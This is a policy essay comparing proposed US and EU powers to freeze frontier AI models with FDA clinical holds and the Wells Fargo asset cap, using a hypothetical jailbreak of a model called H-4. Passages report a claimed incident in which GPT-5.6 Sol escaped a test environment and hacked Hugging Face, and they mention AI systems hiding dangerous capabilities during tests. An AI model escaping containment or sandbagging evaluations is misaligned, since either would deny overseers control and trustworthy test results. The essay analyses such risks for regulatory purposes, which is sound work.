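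Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* reported that an earlier draft would have let an attorney general ask a court to block a model that a private verifier found too dangerous. The July bill gave the power to the Secretary of Commerce instead.

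Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That goes well beyond the market powers in the EU Act. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

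- the model helps someone develop or release a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon, in a way that is not publicly available;
- the model carries out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- the model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so a risk can be imminent even if the catastrophe itself is not. Halden's jailbreak could qualify on the day testers find it if the help H-4 gives is serious enough and attackers cannot get it elsewhere. A court might still read "imminent" more strictly, because Congress would presumably have included the word for a reason.

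Anthropic defended Fable 5 by arguing that less capable models could produce the same results. That defence would be weak under this definition. The bill excludes information that people can already get in much the same form, but only if it comes from a source "other than a foundation model", such as a search engine or a textbook, which rules out GPT-5.5. Anthropic could still argue that help from a rival's public model is "publicly available" in the ordinary sense, and the text does not settle that point.

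An order comes in two stages, provisional and final. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the risk is too urgent to wait, the developer gets that chance afterwards. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must then decide within another 30. If Halden asked on the tenth day and the Secretary took all 30 days to decide, five days would remain to issue a final order.

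A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on current facts. This resembles the sunset David Zaring proposed for bank growth caps and has the same weakness.

Unlike the June letter, an order under Section 8 would have to describe the cause of the risk "with reasonable particularity". The Secretary must also state the criteria for lifting the order and, if a repair would remove the risk, describe the repair. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those criteria or if the risk has gone for some other reason. A developer can apply for release at any time and must get an answer within 14 days.

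This reverses the division of work in banking, where the firm writes the remediation plan. A description from the government gives Halden a definite target, but Halden's engineers probably know more about fixing H-4 than anyone at the Commerce Department. The bill also lets the Secretary issue an order when no repair is known. That would be right for some failures, but the order could then last as long as the Secretary kept renewing it.

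The Secretary may restrict a single use, group of customers or way of reaching the model, so an order could ban new customers or new tools while existing service continued. An order also covers modified versions of the model and, unless the Secretary decides otherwise, later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. If Halden had used H-4 to generate much of H-5's training data after receiving the order, the order would cover H-5. If Halden had built H-5 separately, the Secretary would have to name H-5 and make a finding about it.

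Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, or $900 million over a 90-day order, and willful violations could bring up to 10 years in prison. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, each very large developer would also have to hire a licensed private verifier, which would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary if it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

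Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model based wholly or substantially on imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like a response to the June order, but it might not have prevented that order, because Lutnick's letter was about diversion to foreign military intelligence. A future Secretary could give the same reason to avoid the Section 8 procedure.

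Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected that the July bill left developers to decide whether to release dangerous models. That is true in ordinary cases, because the bill did not require approval before release, but ARI overlooked how much the Secretary could have done in an emergency. ARI's complaint about state laws is stronger. The bill would have immediately blocked new state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, while the market for private verifiers took years to develop. The bill's schedule supports this, since the government would have had 180 days just to write the licensing rules.

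Lori Trahan, a Democrat who cosponsored the July bill, has since put forward a revised version without Obernolte's formal support. According to Hashim and colleagues, it still lets the government block dangerous models and relies on private verifiers. It no longer overrides stronger state laws. They consider it the least prescriptive of the three main bills now before Congress because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The government could therefore block a developer's model even if the developer had not broken any federal safety rule for that model.

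### Approval before release and limits on growth

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 (Targeted News Service). The licensing bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent verification organisations doing the testing. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect put the administration's current practice into law. GPT-5.6 went through a similar process in June, but without a statutory basis.

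Under MONITOR, the government could hold back H-5 without a freeze by withholding approval until Halden had shown that the H-4 jailbreak no longer worked. But H-4 itself would already have its approval, and a licensing law needs a separate power to suspend or revoke a licence if a fault appears later. Most of the cases so far involved products that people were already using.

A narrower bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would mainly impose a testing requirement. Developers above a certain computing threshold would have to submit their models to a Department of Energy testing programme before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for later regulation (U.S. Congress,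 *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the senators were pressing for a vote in September.

The SAFE AI Act combines more kinds of power than any of these. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline on November 19 and then a discussion draft. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs promised civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Beyer said the sponsors were still asking experts for comments, so the details could change before they introduce a bill.

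Hashim and colleagues describe a much more hands-on system than the one in MONITOR. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This could keep Halden from using H-5 in its own research as well as from launching it. Losing internal use matters because a developer that can keep using a stronger model privately has less reason to repair it quickly.

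The draft would also let CAISI require developers to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing a model, which could presumably mean computing power. This is the closest match in any AI proposal to the asset cap on Wells Fargo. A limit on capabilities would be harder to apply than an asset cap, because capabilities are measured by a collection of test scores rather than a single figure. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but it would miss gains from better methods.

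As described, the growth limit is a standing rule meant to keep AI development from outpacing human oversight. It would apply even to a developer with a clean record, so it is not a penalty for failure. CAISI might be able to set a tighter limit for a company that had just failed a safety test, which would make the limit much more like a business-line freeze.

The draft's main weakness is its timing. The Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately after enactment, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. During that time, the government could stop a model without having standards for how a developer could make it acceptable.

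The Senate negotiators' September draft, reported by Stan, would have overridden state AI laws as well as establishing a duty of care and a blocking power. None of the three main bills now under consideration would override stronger state protections, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable political shift. Democrats take control of Congress in January. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which would handle much of this legislation, has so far published only six principles, in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

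### Emergency shutdowns and court orders

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security issue graduated orders in emergencies, including an order to shut a model down. As reasons for the bill, Lieu's office cited the shutdown of Anthropic's models in June and an incident in which, by the office's account, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

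The bill would also require companies to have a working way to switch a model off, which may be its most useful provision for a freeze. A suspension order works only if the developer can carry it out, and that is harder when copies of the model are running at several cloud providers. A shutdown does little to make the developer repair anything unless the order specifies the changes required before the model can return.

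Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to persuade a court before it could block a model, whereas under the July FRONTIER Act the Secretary acts first and the developer challenges the order afterwards. The harm that would justify blocking a model is nearly the same in both. In a real emergency, waiting days for a court could be harmful. In Halden's case, a few days' delay would probably do little harm, and a judge could insist on seeing the test results that the public did not get to see in June. The order could also end when Halden proves its repair, if the judge wrote it that way.

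### Which of these powers would create a real freeze

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What the government could stop | Main finding needed | Who decides | Duration and exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | Supply of a model in the EU | Measure is necessary and appropriate; serious concern for mitigation orders | European Commission | No fixed limit; the Commission may accept binding commitments |
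| US export controls | In force | Access by foreigners | Risk of a forbidden use or user | Commerce Department | No fixed limit; ends when the department lifts it |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force | Nothing | None | Developers choose whether to take part | None |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Enacted | Nothing directly; penalties apply | Breach of disclosure or reporting duties | State authorities | None |
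| FRONTIER Act, July text | Introduced; since revised | Development, release or internal use | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90; ends once stated criteria are met |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced | Release of an unapproved model | None; approval is always needed | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Until approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Internal or external deployment; growth in capabilities | Unacceptable danger or failure to meet standards; immediate danger for emergency halts | Commerce Secretary and CAISI | Depends on federal standards; emergency halts come first |
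| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced | Operation of a model | Emergency | Homeland Security Department | Tied to the emergency |
| Anthropic's draft | Circulated | A dangerous model | Imminent threat of mass harm | Court | Set by the court |

The July FRONTIER text comes closest to a freeze in the strict sense, because the Secretary must state what would end the order and lift it when the developer meets those conditions. It differs from a bank freeze mainly in scope, since an order covers only named models and those derived from them, while the cap on Wells Fargo covered the growth of the whole bank. To stop Halden from launching anything new, the Secretary would need a separate finding of catastrophic risk for each unrelated model, even if the underlying problem was careless work by Halden's safety team on all of them.

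Among the laws already in force, only Article 93 gives a regulator the powers needed for a freeze with remediation. The Commission could restrict H-4 to its existing customers, request a specific repair, and promise to lift the restriction once independent experts had confirmed that the repair worked. It would have to design that sequence itself, since the Act does not tie lifting a restriction to completing a repair. The Commerce Department negotiated a similar arrangement in June, when it lifted its controls on Anthropic's model after the company trained a new classifier. Export law would also have allowed the department to keep the controls in place after the repair or to lift them without one.

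The American proposals also leave a gap for less severe failures. Hsu described growth restrictions as the answer to a bank that keeps missing its deadlines, and a developer can miss deadlines repeatedly without creating an imminent danger to 50 people. If Halden promised a repair by March and still had not delivered it by September, the July FRONTIER Act would let the government fine Halden for breaking its own safety framework, but the government could not hold back H-5 for that reason alone.

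## What should trigger a freeze, and how drug regulators decide

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the government would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk before it could stop a model. American drug regulators can stop a trial merely because the company has not told them enough to judge the risk. They have used a written list of triggers for decades, and parts of it would suit AI well.

### Clinical holds

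A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States first files an investigational new drug application with the FDA. The application takes effect 30 calendar days later, and the trial may start, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023).

The grounds for a hold are in section 312.42 of the federal drug rules, reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010). The FDA may hold a Phase 1 trial, the earliest kind in people, on any of five grounds:

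- The trial exposes people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
- The investigators lack the training or experience to run it.
- The brochure that describes the drug to investigators is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
- The application does not contain enough information to assess the risks.
- The drug is for a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, and the company has shut out men or women who could have children because of a possible risk to their fertility or offspring.

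The FDA may also put a Phase 2 or 3 trial on hold if its design is clearly too poor to meet the trial's aims.

The missing-information ground matters most for AI. It puts the burden on the company, because officials may block a trial when they can't tell whether the drug is dangerous. Under the July FRONTIER text, by contrast, the Commerce Secretary would need to find a catastrophic risk in H-4 even if Halden had withheld the test records that would reveal one.

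FDA officials must try to settle the problem with the company before they order a hold, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. They can give the order by telephone, but they must name the trials it covers, explain it briefly, and send written reasons within 30 days. Regenxbio, a gene therapy company, sued in November 2019, claiming that the FDA had put its trials on hold without warning or a reasoned explanation. The agency lifted the hold two months later.

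A full hold stops every trial under an application, while a partial hold stops only some of them, or part of one. In a running trial, the company must stop enrolling patients and normally has to take current patients off the drug, according to FDA's *IND Application Procedures*. The agency can let patients stay on the drug if stopping treatment would endanger them.

To get a hold lifted, the company sends the FDA a "complete response" that addresses every deficiency in the agency's letter. The FDA then has 30 days to lift the hold or explain why it is keeping it. If the FDA misses that deadline, the trial still may not resume, although a new trial may begin if the agency doesn't object in time. The same arrangement would make sense for AI. A developer with a clean record could release a model if the regulator raised no objection in time, but one that had just failed a safety test would have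 to wait for approval.

### How often the FDA stops trials

| Group | Size | Holds | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| First applications to the FDA's drug center, fiscal year 2013 | 1,410 applications | 125 (8.9%) in the first 30 days | More than half became active within a year |
| Trials of gene therapies that use adeno-associated virus | 255 trials | 30 | 18 of the holds concerned toxicity |
| Publicly announced holds on cell and gene therapies, 2020 to 2022 | 33 holds | 33 | About 80% ended, after 6.2 months on average |

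Among the 2013 applications, FDA reviewers cited problems with chemistry and manufacturing most often, ahead of clinical problems and animal toxicology. The most common trigger for the 33 announced holds was an adverse event or a patient's death. Those 33 are probably not typical, since the public usually learns of a hold only if the company discloses it.

None of these figures gives an error rate. The FDA lifts most holds, but often because the company has changed something, so a lifted hold isn't necessarily a mistaken one. Counting the mistakes would require knowing what would have happened in the trials that the FDA stopped. A product can also still win approval after a hold. Applied Clinical Trials' *Evolving tools and perspectives for the development of cell and gene therapies*, the source of the figures on the 255 trials, gives the gene therapies Skysona and Hemgenix as examples.

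The hold rate also depends heavily on how officials use their discretion. At the FDA's biologics center, the share of applications on hold fell from 26% in fiscal year 2021 to 8.4% by the third quarter of fiscal year 2024, according to RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024). A senior official there credited new internal procedures, staff training and earlier contact with companies. At the drug center, total holds rose from 234 in 2018 to 380 (121 of them partial) in fiscal year 2022. Some of that increase may reflect more applications.

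Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, told Pink Sheet that the agency often starts asking questions on about the 29th day, and that some trials never come off hold even after several rounds of questions. He suspected that reviewers did this to get more time, because the 30-day deadline is so short. Any regulator whose only choices are to stop a product or let it through by a deadline could plausibly have the same problem.

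Triggers also slow down companies that never receive a hold. In FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), the head of the biologics center wrote that companies fearing holds routinely submit more data than the agency needs, which delays their trials. The FDA has since begun a pilot in which its staff review parts of an application before the company formally files it, and it hopes this will catch problems early enough to avoid some holds (FDA, 2026). An AI regulator could similarly test a model's safeguards while the developer is still building them.

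### False data and the Ranbaxy case

If a company has lied about one drug, regulators have reason to doubt what it has told them about others. The FDA faced this problem after 1988, when investigations found that eleven generic-drug companies had falsified data and that four FDA employees had taken illegal gratuities. The agency responded with *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991), which became known as the Application Integrity Policy.

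When the FDA applies the policy, it stops the scientific review of every affected application to check first whether the data are reliable. Officials generally need evidence of a pattern or practice of wrongful acts that raises a significant question about the data. Under the staff procedures, FDA's *Application Integrity Policy*, two instances can make a pattern. A wrongful act can be an omission, and it doesn't have to be deliberate, so errors caused by incompetence or poor procedures count.

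To get its reviews restarted, a company must remove the people involved from any authority over FDA matters. It must also bring in outside consultants, who give their reports to the agency and the company at the same time. The chief executive or another top official signs a corrective action plan, and FDA inspectors return to check that the company has carried it out. The agency ordinarily won't let a company fix a fraudulent application by substituting better data, so the company has to file a new one.

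The FDA used the policy in 2009 against Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs. In late 2004 an executive had told a board subcommittee that the company had falsified data on more than 200 products in over 40 countries, according to Fortune's *The latest to claim fraud at generic Lipitor maker Ranbaxy* (2013). Dinesh Thakur, who had carried out the internal investigation, reported the matter to the FDA in 2005, according to CBS News' *Leading generic drug maker faked test results for FDA approval*. Auditors eventually found more than 1,600 errors in at least 15 applications, many of which looked minor on their own. An FDA document lists 122 transcription errors in drug stability reports and treats such errors as false information that mattered to the agency's review.

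In September 2008, the FDA blocked imports from three Ranbaxy plants over manufacturing violations. The following February, it applied the integrity policy to one of them, Paonta Sahib, and stopped reviewing any application that relied on the plant's data. It did this because of false data, even though it said it had no evidence of substandard drugs from the plant and had identified no health risk. It advised patients to keep taking their medicine (FDA, 2009).

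A later investigation found that Ranbaxy had backdated tests and reported results for samples that did not exist, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*. In 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to felony charges, and Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million in criminal and civil penalties (HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013)). Paonta Sahib was still on FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List* in August 2026, more than 17 years after the agency added it.

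The FDA rarely uses the policy. In August, 11 firms were on the list, five of them out of business as far as the agency knew, and the agency had added only one firm since Ranbaxy. The policy can also be slow to apply. Four years passed between the board presentation and the FDA's action, even though the FDA did not have to prove that any patient had been harmed. The delay came from finding the false data and proving how extensive they were.

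### Serious incidents

For AI, an obvious trigger is a serious incident, such as an attacker using H-4 to black out a city. To prove that H-4 was responsible, a regulator would need Halden's records of the attacker's conversations with the model, data from the grid operator, and evidence that the attacker could not easily have caused the blackout without H-4.

The last of these, evidence that the model contributed substantially, is the hardest to get, but without it the trigger would often cause unwarranted freezes. Criminals use popular software like everyone else, so a widely used model will turn up in many investigations without having made much difference. Drug regulators have a similar difficulty when a very ill patient dies during a trial, because the illness may have caused the death rather than the drug. Requiring evidence of a substantial contribution should make false alarms rare,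 but the investigation could take months.

A regulator could restrict the relevant function for a few weeks while it investigates an incident. But incidents are a poor trigger on their own, because the harm has already happened and a developer that must report its own incidents has a reason to hide them.

### Dangerous test results and the jailbreak severity scale

Tests can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. A capability test measures what a model can do, and a safeguard test measures whether users can get it to do those things despite its safeguards. High capability isn't a failure in itself, as the GPT-5.6 episode illustrates. To impose a freeze, a regulator should have to show that the model has a dangerous capability and that people can get past the safeguards. Independent testers should be able to reproduce the result on the version that customers use.

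A trigger that covered every jailbreak would misfire constantly. Anthropic expects testers to find many minor ones in its models, and it pointed out after the June order that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on one. Soon afterwards the company published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Raters score a jailbreak on four points:

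| Factor | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gains nothing over existing tools | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
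| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The four scores add up to a provisional level, which raters may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for example, if the developer has no quick fix or the jailbreak has exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores.

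Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic used the same reasoning to defend Fable 5 against the Amazon report.

Anthropic's baseline changes with the market. If three developers release models with the same weakness, the capability gain from jailbreaking any one of them falls, and all three may score low. The July FRONTIER Act, by contrast, does not excuse a model just because another foundation model offers the same help. Anthropic's baseline is right for estimating what a freeze on one model would achieve, because attackers could switch to a rival. A regulator responsible for the whole industry should also measure each model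 against what people can do without AI, and act on all three developers if necessary.

The discoverability score needs similar care. Halden's jailbreak would score zero because government testers found it and kept it secret. That secrecy is a good reason to give Halden a few days to respond, but not to let H-5 go on sale with the same weakness, because attackers may find the technique later.

The scale covers only cyberattacks and comes from a company that had just lost its best model for 18 days over a jailbreak it considered minor. It also doesn't set the level at which a government should step in. A regulator could choose CJS-3, for example, and require outside testers to confirm the score. For a jailbreak like Halden's, the regulator could instead act on the type of harm. Anthropic's own classifiers are meant to block all help with sabotaging power systems, but they allow some work useful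 to both attackers and defenders.

### Breaches of the developer's own safety framework

A regulator could also hold a developer to its published promises. The most relevant is a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if its safeguards are not good enough for its capabilities. In a well-written version, Halden would promise to pause if H-5 reached a specified capability score and failed a specified safeguard test. To prove a breach, a regulator would need only the two results and the release date.

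Few frameworks are that clear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests.

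A breach of such a framework is hard to prove because the company has promised so little. California can fine a developer for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what legally counts as a violation is still unclear. The trigger would mostly fail by not setting off a freeze. When it did set one off, the freeze would tend to fall on the developers that had made the most precise promises, sometimes over trivial lapses such as a late report.

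If breaching a safety framework could trigger a freeze, developers would have a reason to write vaguer frameworks, and some have already weakened their commitments without a clear justification. A law could prevent this by requiring every framework to contain a few specific promises, including a pause commitment, and by holding developers to the version in force when each model was released. Only a breach of those core promises should be grounds for a freeze.

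### False or withheld information

The integrity policy carries over to AI better than any other part of drug law. Every other trigger relies on information from the developer, so a regulator that can't trust Halden's data can't trust its repairs either. Halden might report only its best test runs, for example, or give government testers stronger safeguards than its customers get. The regulator would look for proof in raw test logs, internal messages and whistleblower accounts, and would repeat the tests on the model sold to customers.

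A freeze triggered by deliberate falsification would seldom be a false alarm, as long as the falsified information mattered to the regulator's decision. Honest error is a more problematic trigger, because a model's score can change with the wording of a question or the tools the model has, so two testers may honestly disagree. The FDA's requirement of a pattern would help, but counting negligent errors, as the FDA does, would be harsh while testing methods are still changing. A regulator could ask for a correction after the first honest mistake and reserve a freeze for repeated errors or deliberate deception.

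Test results may also be unreliable through no fault of the developer. Stelling and colleagues list the possibility that an AI system hides dangerous capabilities during tests. If testers suspected H-5 of doing this, it would be reckless to release the model on the strength of those tests, though it would be wrong to accuse Halden of lying. The better precedent is a clinical hold for missing information, which would require Halden to wait until someone had devised a more reliable test.

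### Missed deadlines

A missed deadline under an earlier order is the easiest trigger to prove, since the order sets the date and an examiner can check whether the work is finished. Regulators can already limit a bank's growth on this ground, and it would let a regulator hold back H-5 without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

Regulators would rarely be wrong about whether a developer had missed a deadline. They could still be unfair if the deadline was unrealistic, the unfinished item was trivial, or Halden had spent two months waiting for their comments on its plan. Pausing the deadline during a regulator's review would solve the last problem, and limiting the trigger to essential repairs would deal with the second. But a missed deadline can only justify further action against a developer already under an order, so something else has to start the process.

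### Fifty people, a billion dollars and "imminent"

The fixed thresholds in the July FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill keep officials from treating every embarrassing failure as a catastrophe. But the thresholds are defined by the size of a harm that has not happened, while testers measure things like how often H-4 gives correct instructions for attacking a grid controller. To compare a test result with a threshold, testers have to estimate how many attackers would try, how many would succeed, and how long the power would stay off.

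The July bill also counts only harm from a single incident. A hundred attacks that each cost $20 million would do $2 billion in damage, but none would come close to the threshold. That may be acceptable for an emergency power, but it is a reason to set a lower bar for milder measures. The bill requires a "foreseeable and material" risk but doesn't set a minimum probability, so one official might act on a 1% chance of a billion-dollar attack while another waited for 20%.

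Requiring "imminent" harm creates a different problem. A jailbreak may sit unused for months and then cause a disaster within hours of becoming public, so by the time harm is clearly imminent, a freeze may be too late. Drug law handles urgency better. The FDA can order a hold over a slower danger, and it can skip its discussion with the company when the risk is immediate and serious. The July bill similarly lets the Secretary act before giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. Congress could keep urgency as the test for that shortcut and drop it as a condition for restricting a model at all.

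### When a freeze is worth its cost

A freeze is worth imposing if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

probability of harm × size of harm × share of the harm the freeze would avert > cost of the freeze

A freeze usually prevents well under 100% of the harm, because attackers may use another model and existing customers keep their access. Its downsides include the developer's lost sales and whatever users lose by waiting.

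Suppose, using invented numbers, that H-4's weakness is real, that H-5 shares it, and that there is a 2% chance someone will use it in the next 13 weeks for an attack that does $10 billion in damage. A freeze on H-5 and on new customers for H-4 would avert 40% of that expected harm and cost $50 million. The expected benefit is 0.02 × $10 billion × 0.4, or $80 million, so the freeze is worth $30 million more than it costs.

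That assumes the testers are right. Suppose a regulator tests 100 models, of which 10 have a weakness this serious. The test catches nine of them but also wrongly flags nine of the 90 sound models (10%), so half of the 18 flags are false. Freezing all 18 models would cost $900 million and avert $720 million in harm, a net loss of $180 million, even though the test is right 90% of the time. With these figures, at least 62.5% of the flags would have to be correct for the freezes to pay off.

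Testing the 18 flagged models again changes the result if the second test is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first test's. It will then confirm about eight of the nine real weaknesses and one of the nine false ones. The regulator would freeze about nine models, at a cost of $450 million, and avert about $648 million in harm. Even if the retest took a week and lost a thirteenth of that benefit, the harm averted would still exceed the cost by nearly $150 million. But if both tests made the same mistake, for example by comparing the models with an outdated list of public hacking tools, the second would add almost nothing.

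The regulator should also compare a freeze with cheaper measures. Suppose it could order a flagged developer to block all work on grid-control software, which would cost $5 million and avert 10% of the harm. After the first test, when half the flags are false, this narrow order has an expected net benefit of $5 million per model, while a full freeze has an expected net loss of $10 million. Once the second test confirms the weakness, the full freeze is better, with an expected net benefit of $22 million against $13 million for the narrow order. It therefore makes sense to issue the narrow order at once and impose the full freeze if the second test confirms the weakness.

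The same arithmetic can be applied to the legislative thresholds. If the attack would do only $1 billion in damage, its probability would have to be above 12.5%, rather than 2%, to justify the $50 million freeze. For a $100 billion catastrophe, a probability of about one in 800 would be enough.

Nobody can estimate such probabilities precisely, and reasonable experts could differ by a factor of ten, which would be enough to reverse the decision in the example. The rule is still useful because it forces a regulator to state its estimates, which the developer can then challenge. The June order on Fable 5 came with no public estimate of how likely an attack was or how much the order would reduce the risk.

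### Automatic and discretionary triggers

A freeze can take effect automatically as soon as an event defined in law occurs, or the law can let officials decide whether to impose it. The bank rule that stops growth when capital falls too low is automatic. The FDA has discretion, because its rules provide only that it "may" put a clinical trial on hold.

Automatic triggers are predictable and leave officials less room to punish a company they dislike or spare one they favour. They also reduce the risk that a regulator hesitates for years. But they need clear measurements, and AI has few of them. A law that froze any model above a fixed score on a jailbreak test would go out of date quickly, and developers would train their models to pass it.

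Whether a freeze is automatic should depend on how easily officials can verify the event that triggers it. They can check without much judgment whether a developer has missed a deadline for an essential repair, refused to let testers in, or failed to hand over required records. Any of these could trigger an automatic hold on new releases until the developer complies. An official would need to weigh the evidence in cases of incidents, jailbreaks and suspected deception.

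Even an automatic hold needs an exception. The FDA's integrity policy lets it continue reviewing a drug if that is clearly in the interest of public health, according to the model letter in the agency's *AIP Procedures*. Halden could similarly be allowed to release a patch for H-4, or to give a hospital a tool it urgently needs, while H-5 stayed on hold.

Discretionary triggers also need a safeguard against the opposite problem, officials who know about a danger and do nothing. A law could give the regulator 14 days after a confirmed CJS-3 or CJS-4 jailbreak to either restrict the model or publish its reasons for not doing so. The regulator could keep technical details secret so that attackers don't learn the method. In Halden's case, officials would have to sign a decision to let H-5 go ahead.

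## What a freeze should cover, and how bank regulators limit growth

A regulator with good grounds for a freeze must decide how much of the company to stop. The fault can spread through products left running, but a broader freeze may hold back unrelated work. Bank regulators have faced this choice for years. They can seldom close a large bank over bad management, because depositors need their money and businesses need their loans. Instead, they let the bank keep serving customers but limit its growth, usually through a consent order that also lists the problems it must fix. The limit may apply to the bank's total size, its new products or the number of new customers.

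### Wells Fargo

In September 2016 regulators fined Wells Fargo $185 million over fake accounts that its employees had created to earn bonuses. Further penalties followed (Burgess, 2021), and on February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve ordered the bank to stop growing. Federal Reserve officials blamed a strategy that put growth ahead of risk management, and weak controls that kept serious problems from reaching the board (*Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo*, 2018). Every current director had to sign the order. The bank was to replace three of them by April and a fourth by the end of the year.

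The order capped the bank's total assets at their level at the end of 2017, which was $1.95 trillion (Schroeder and Anand, 2025, *Fed lifts Wells Fargo’s asset cap, citing progress from sales scandal*). A bank's assets are mostly the loans it has made, the securities it owns and its cash. Wells Fargo could still accept deposits and make loans, but both tend to increase its assets, so once it reached the cap it had to reduce other assets to make room.

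The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) measured size as an average over two quarters. The bank could reach $1.97 trillion in one quarter if it had held no more than $1.93 trillion in the quarter before. The averaging kept a brief surge in deposits from putting the bank in breach.

The bank had 60 days to write two plans. One had to explain how the directors would hold senior managers accountable, set up a risk department independent of the business lines, and align pay with good risk management. The other covered daily controls, including tests of whether each business line was following the law and a review of how the bank compensated customers it had harmed. Once the Fed accepted the plans, the bank had 10 days to adopt them, and its board had to report progress every quarter.

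An outside expert acceptable to the Fed would then review the results by September 30, 2018. The Fed could lift the cap after that review, without waiting for a later one on whether the improvements had lasted. Wells Fargo said in *CEO Sloan cites efforts well underway to enhance company’s compliance* that it was confident it would meet the terms. The timetable allowed about eight months for the first review, but the cap stayed in place for 88 months.

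The bank adapted to the cap by choosing which assets to keep. In January 2019, with the cap due to last at least through that year, American Banker's *Wells Fargo* reported that the bank might have to sell more nonessential assets to make room for its core lending. Because the cap limited only total assets, it did nothing to direct money toward the businesses with the worst faults.

That may be why another regulator, the OCC, later added a narrower restriction. In September 2021 it fined Wells Fargo $250 million for failing to meet a 2018 order. It also limited the bank's future activities until the bank fixed its mortgage servicing, which lacked an adequate programme for borrowers in difficulty, according to RegReport's *Wells Fargo fined $250 million over loss mitigation deficiencies* (2021).

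The Fed lifted the cap on June 3, 2025, after assessing the bank's governance and risk management and reviewing the outside expert's work (Federal Reserve, 2025). Fed governor Michael Barr credited focused managers, a strong board and strict supervision, and warned that all three would have to continue (RegReport, *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo*, 2025). A limit on size can't by itself stop a bank from mistreating its existing customers. In June 2025, the House Financial Services Committee Democrats sent the Fed a list of the bank's other penalties, including a $35 million fine from the Securities and Exchange Commission for failing to act in the best interest of investment clients.

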